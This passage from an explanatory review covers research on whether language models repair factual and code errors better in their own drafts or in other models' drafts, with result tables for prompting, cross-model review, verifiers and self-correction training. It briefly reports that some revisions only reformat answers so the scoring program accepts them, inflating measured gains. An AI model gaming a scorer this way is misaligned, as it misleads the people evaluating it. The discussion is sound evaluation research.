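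A successful repair would remove the false claim, keep the true ones and add no new errors. Where the prompt supplies the right year, the repaired text should also contain it. Suppose the results for one pair of prompts looked like this:

| Model | Success when told what to write | Success when told what to avoid | Difference | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 1.8 |
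| Large | 92% | 88% | 4 points | 1.6 |

Positive guidance raises the small model's success rate by 15 percentage points and the large model's by 4, but the large model had only 12 points left to gain. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rise by nearly the same factor, 1.8 for the small model and 1.6 for the large one. The test therefore needs errors hard enough that the large model does not succeed nearly every time. With independent samples, it would also need about 430 claims for each of the four combinations of model and guidance to have an 80% chance of detecting the 11-point gap.

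The results would then identify the cause. If small models did better with the positive instruction only when it included the correct year, 1948, they would need facts more than positive wording. If they also did better when both prompts supplied the same information, the wording itself would matter. If they did better only when the negative instruction mentioned the false year, 1958, leaving that year out of the prompt would be enough.

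## Would a different model, or special training, repair better?

A model may repair its own draft badly because it wrote the draft and overlooks the same errors again. It may also be too weak for the task. In the first case, any other model of similar ability should do better. In the second, only a stronger model would, or the same model after more training.

A model may repair its own draft poorly because it also wrote the draft, or because it is simply weak. One way to tell is to test two models, A and B, that are equally good at repairing a third model's drafts. Each writes a biography of Agnes Torvald, then repairs both biographies. If the problem is using the same model to write and repair, each model will repair the other's draft better than the other does. If the problem is weakness, all four repairs will turn out about equally well.

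Most experiments pair models of unequal ability, so any improvement may come only from the stronger model. To show that mixing models helps, the pair has to beat the stronger model working alone or paired with itself.

### A stronger model in the final step

Besides handing models their own flagged claims, Jang and colleagues tested teams of models on clinical questions. In one arrangement, three copies of a model propose answers, three more copies read the proposals and answer again, and a last copy, the aggregator, combines the results into one answer with an explanation. The researchers saved the earlier answers and replaced only the aggregator. The table gives the share of claims in the final explanation that medical references contradicted, according to Gemma-4-31B-it:

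| Aggregator | Answering alone | Llama's proposals | Qwen's proposals | GPT-5.4-mini's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.2% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 5.6% | 6.0% | 7.8% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.0% | 11.1% | 9.3% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 14.0% | 14.8% | 8.7% | 3.1% |

When GPT-5.4-mini replaced Llama in building answers from Llama's proposals, the rate of factual contradictions fell from 14.8% to 4.4%. But GPT-5.4-mini's rate is 4.2% when it answers alone, so using Llama's proposals gave no improvement over that. All three replacements differed from Llama, yet the reductions ranged from 3.7 to 10.4 points, and each replacement finished slightly above its own solo rate. This is consistent with the gain coming from the replacement's own accuracy rather than from its being a different model.

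When GPT-5.4-mini made the proposals, no other aggregator did measurably better than GPT-5.4-mini itself, on this task or on the two that used patient records. A stronger model didn't always help, either. On the task of finding unsupported statements in discharge summaries, replacing Qwen with GPT-5.4-mini left contradictions of the record at about 10%.

Llama's 3.1% in the last column looks odd for the weakest model, but Llama probably kept most of the good proposals' content. Jang and colleagues observe that errors stay common only when both positions are weak. The experiment is an imperfect test of repair because the aggregator saw the original question, wrote a new explanation and had no flagged claims to fix.

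### Two models reviewing each other's code

The fullest comparison of writers and reviewers among recent models concerns programs, not facts. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's, without running the code, and returned a final program:

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken |
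|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Claude was the better reviewer of both models' drafts, including its own. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Claude as the reviewer of GPT-5.5's drafts produced six more correct programs, while replacing Claude with GPT-5.5 as the reviewer of Claude's drafts produced ten fewer. Neither mixed pair beat Claude working alone, so the results suggest that a reviewer's strength matters more than whether it differs from the writer. Xiang and colleagues are more cautious, because Claude's drafts were so much better to begin with that a reviewer had few errors to fix and many correct programs to break.

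They also read some of the cases by hand. In these, helpful reviews usually fixed one part of a program, while harmful ones replaced a working design with a new one. The prompt may have encouraged these replacements, since every reviewer had to write a complete program even when the draft needed no change.

A stronger model isn't necessarily better at correcting its own mistakes, which may be harder to fix than a weaker model's. On the mathematics tests in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected only 16.7% of its errors, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for a Claude model.

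### Do models protect their own drafts?

A model might also resist correcting a text because it wrote the text itself. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested this with four older or mid-range models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. Each wrote drafts that broke a simple rule, such as a requirement to write in capitals. A program confirmed that a proposed edit fixed the problem without breaking another rule, and the model then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from another family judged the same edit in a new conversation.

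Authors rejected 15.3% of these good edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 12.9 points fewer rejections by authors to 2.7 points more, so authors are unlikely to have a strong tendency to defend their own work here. When they did reject an edit, they nearly always named a flaw in it, such as a spoiled rhyme in a limerick. But the model families differed in strictness, which makes the comparison less certain. There is also less room to argue about a rule on capitals than about a disputed date.

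Changing only the stated author gives a similar result. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated the same answer about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when a label credited it to them instead of to another model. In the main comparison, they corrected every wrong answer under both labels. This is more encouraging than the blind spot Tsui found, but the errors may have been easy to spot.

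So the models seem to accept good corrections to their own text. If they have a handicap, it is probably in finding the errors.

### Second opinions on where the errors are

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied how well 37 open models from families such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek judge answers. They measured what a verifier adds as:

gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (share of all answers that are right)

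If 60% of a model's answers are right, and 75% of the answers the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. A system would improve by roughly that much if the model kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer.

Gains were smallest when a model checked itself and largest when it checked models from other families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose answers resembled their own. This is the best evidence that verifiers work better when they differ from the model they check, although some of the gain may come from the verifier's strength. A strong verifier that checks other families is mostly checking weaker models, whose answers leave more room for improvement.

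Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as supplying it.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, returned to the errors planted in work by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 did not score significantly better than Claude reviewing in a new session, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than Claude. But different models found partly different errors. One review by Claude and one by another model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%.

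Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the extra errors found may again be due more to the reviewer's ability than to its being a different model. Song planted the errors, so Claude had no particular reason to overlook them, and a fair test of shared blind spots would need mistakes the writer made itself.

Different models can also make the same mistakes. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

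### Other models' answers as evidence

Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, use other models in a different way. Their system, Finch-Zk, is often described as cross-model correction, but by default the model that wrote the draft also repairs it. The other models supply answers for comparison:

1. Four models write ten more answers to reworded versions of the question.
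2. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, compares every sentence of the draft with each of these answers. It scores agreement as 0, a contradiction as 1 and an unclear case as 0.5.
3. The system takes a weighted average, in which a contradiction counts four times as much as an unclear case and an agreement twice as much. It flags a sentence that scores above 0.33.
4. The repairer rewrites the flagged sentences, then revises the whole answer with the other answers in view.

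Suppose five of the ten answers agree that Torvald joined in 1958, three give another year and two don't mention it. The score is (3 × 4 × 1 + 2 × 1 × 0.5) / (3 × 4 + 2 × 1 + 5 × 2) = 13/24, or 0.54. The system flags the sentence even though only three answers disagree with it. In a real example, a draft biography of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport said he earned his doctorate at Berkeley, and Finch-Zk changed this to Brandeis University.

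The main test used 198 of the GPQA science questions, which mix factual knowledge with reasoning. An automated judge also compared each full response with a reference explanation:

| Writer | Repairer | Source of the other answers | Right final answers | Responses judged accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | None | None | 71.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | 71.7% | 57.6% |
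| Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Four models | 75.8% | 59.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Llama 4 Maverick | Four models | 74.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | None | None | 68.2% | 42.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Maverick | Four models | 76.8% | 90.9% |

For Claude's drafts, using answers from other models led to about eight more correct final answers, while having another model do the repair instead of Claude led to two fewer. The other models were therefore useful as a source of information, but it made little difference which model did the rewriting.

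In the last column, Llama scored as highly when it repaired its own drafts as when it repaired another model's. Those scores therefore don't show that a different repairer helps, although Goel and colleagues suggest that one can remedy the writer's biases. The judge also passed 90.4% of the responses in a condition where only 74.8% chose the right option, so it must have passed many that reached a wrong conclusion. Something about Llama's rewrites evidently made the judge more likely to pass them.

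In its standard form, Finch-Zk also costs about 40 times as much as a single answer. It has no outside source to settle disagreements between the models, and it misses any error they all share.

### Training a model to revise

Instead of bringing in another model, developers can train the original one to correct itself. An early method for small models, called Intrinsic Self-Correction (2024), fine-tuned them on examples of a model detecting and amending its own errors. STaSC, by Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina (2025), in *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models*, has the model generate its own examples. Each round has four steps:

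1. The model answers each training question several times.
2. It writes several revisions of each answer.
3. A program compares the answers with the key and keeps the revisions that improved. If *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it keeps a pair of first answer *y*₁ and revision *y*₂ when *r*(*y*₂) > *r*(*y*₁).
4. Fine-tuning adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to produce the kept revisions.

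If the model changed its answer about Torvald from 1958 to the correct 1948, the filter would add the pair to the training set. It would leave out a change from 1958 to 1951, which is still wrong, and a correct 1948 that stayed the same. A looser version of the filter also keeps right answers that stay right, which should teach the model when to leave an answer alone. The looser filter gave no better results than the stricter one for either of the two models tested, and sometimes gave worse ones.

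Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained on 500 factual questions and tested on 500 others, with no answer key or search at test time. The first answers came either from the untrained model or from the latest trained version:

| Model | Source of first answers | First answers right | Revised answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-mini | Untrained model | 29.4% | 37.4% |
| Phi3-mini | Trained model | 39.2% | 39.4% |
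| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Untrained model | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Trained model | 23.6% | 23.0% |

Phi3-mini's eight-point gain in the first row is real progress on correcting factuality errors from memory alone. But the second row, where the trained model also wrote the first answers, weakens the case for repair. Those answers were already about as good as the revisions, so the second pass added almost nothing. Training on corrections had taught the model to answer better the first time. Qwen's second pass gained nothing in either case. The trained scores are also slightly inflated, because each is the best of several rounds on the test questions.

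Reinforcement learning goes further by rewarding the model for its results instead of showing it examples to copy. In PASR, a method by Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, the model revises its reasoning while it is still working on an answer. The reward for each attempt is the sum of three parts:

*R* = *r*(format) + *r*(accuracy) + *r*(refinement)

The format score is 1 or −1. A stronger model with a reference answer scores accuracy from 0 to 1. The third part compares the revised answer's accuracy with the average accuracy of ordinary answers sampled without revision. The score is 1 if revising clearly helped, −1 if it clearly hurt, and −0.5 if it made no real difference, which discourages needless changes.

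Han and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and retested older methods on the same model. One of these, SCoRe, also uses reinforcement learning, but for revising complete answers:

| Training | Common-sense questions | General knowledge | Average of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 62.8% | 46.0% | 55.9% |
| Intrinsic Self-Correction | 50.1% | 35.0% | 43.7% |
| SCoRe | 46.4% | 56.0% | 48.2% |
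| PASR | 67.0% | 75.0% | 61.7% |

Two of the three methods lowered the model's average score compared with no added training. SCoRe did better on the newer Qwen3-8B, where it raised the average from 60.9% to 64.0%, so a method that suits one model may harm another. These results also come from the PASR team, whose own method competes with the ones tested.

PASR's 29-point gain in general knowledge is hard to attribute to better recall, since the reward does not supply facts that the model lacks at test time. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) reports that in small and mid-sized models, a revision can seem to correct an answer when it only reformats it so that the scoring program can read it. This may explain some of PASR's gain, but Han and colleagues don't say how much.

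### Detectors that also correct

A separate model can also learn to do the whole repair. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to name the type of hallucination in a text, mark the false words and write a corrected version, all in one response. In their example, a text lists BERT, GPT-2 and TF-IDF as pre-trained language models. The trained model marks TF-IDF, a formula for weighting words, and replaces it with RoBERTa.

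The researchers used GPT-4o to insert errors of 11 types into correct texts, from contradictions of a source to invented people. After automatic checks, they had about 90,000 training examples, each with the original text as the target correction. HAD therefore learned to undo errors inserted on purpose, which may be easier to spot than those in a model's ordinary output.

On a test set made the same way and checked by people, HAD distinguished hallucinated texts from correct ones 89.1% of the time. Its corrections scored 78.0% for word overlap with the original text, but a failed correction can also score high on this measure. For example, a "correction" of Torvald's 25-word biography that left 1958 in place would still match 24 words.

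HAD was much weaker on facts it had to recall. Its F1 score for identifying factual recall errors was only 35.9%, and it often labelled them as correct. The researchers blamed this mainly on missing background knowledge. Tests on other datasets measured only detection, so they don't show whether HAD can repair errors outside its own data.

In another case, a fine-tuned corrector made answers less accurate. *FactCorrector* (2026) compares several correctors on long answers by Mixtral-8x22B. On one set of questions, a corrector fine-tuned for the task lowered factual precision by 0.09, while the paper's main method raised it by 0.02. Both changes are small compared with the variation between answers, about 0.2.

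### The newest models

Results for models from the second half of 2026 come mostly from tasks other than factual writing. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) had three models turn word problems into mathematical models for optimisation software, then repair their own work. Here a hallucination is something like a constraint that the problem doesn't contain, which is close to a faithfulness error. One method simply asked the model to check for hallucinations, fix them and keep the rest. The other, OPT-Kraken, split the work into separate stages for detection, repair and a final audit:

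| Model | Right before repair | Simple prompt: wrong fixed | Simple prompt: right broken | OPT-Kraken: wrong fixed | OPT-Kraken: right broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.2% | 7.9% | 6.6% | 29.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.8% | 21.3% | 0.3% | 36.9% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.8% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 0.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best first drafts but gained least from the simple prompt, finishing at 51.7%, because it broke almost as many right answers as it fixed wrong ones. With OPT-Kraken, the same model reached 65.7% and broke none. A better procedure therefore helped without a change of model, although OPT-Kraken also gave the model more information than the simple prompt did, such as feedback from running the result.

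None of the experiments in this section tested the flagship models released in November 2026. None of them had two equally strong recent models each write long factual answers and then repair the false claims in their own answers and each other's.
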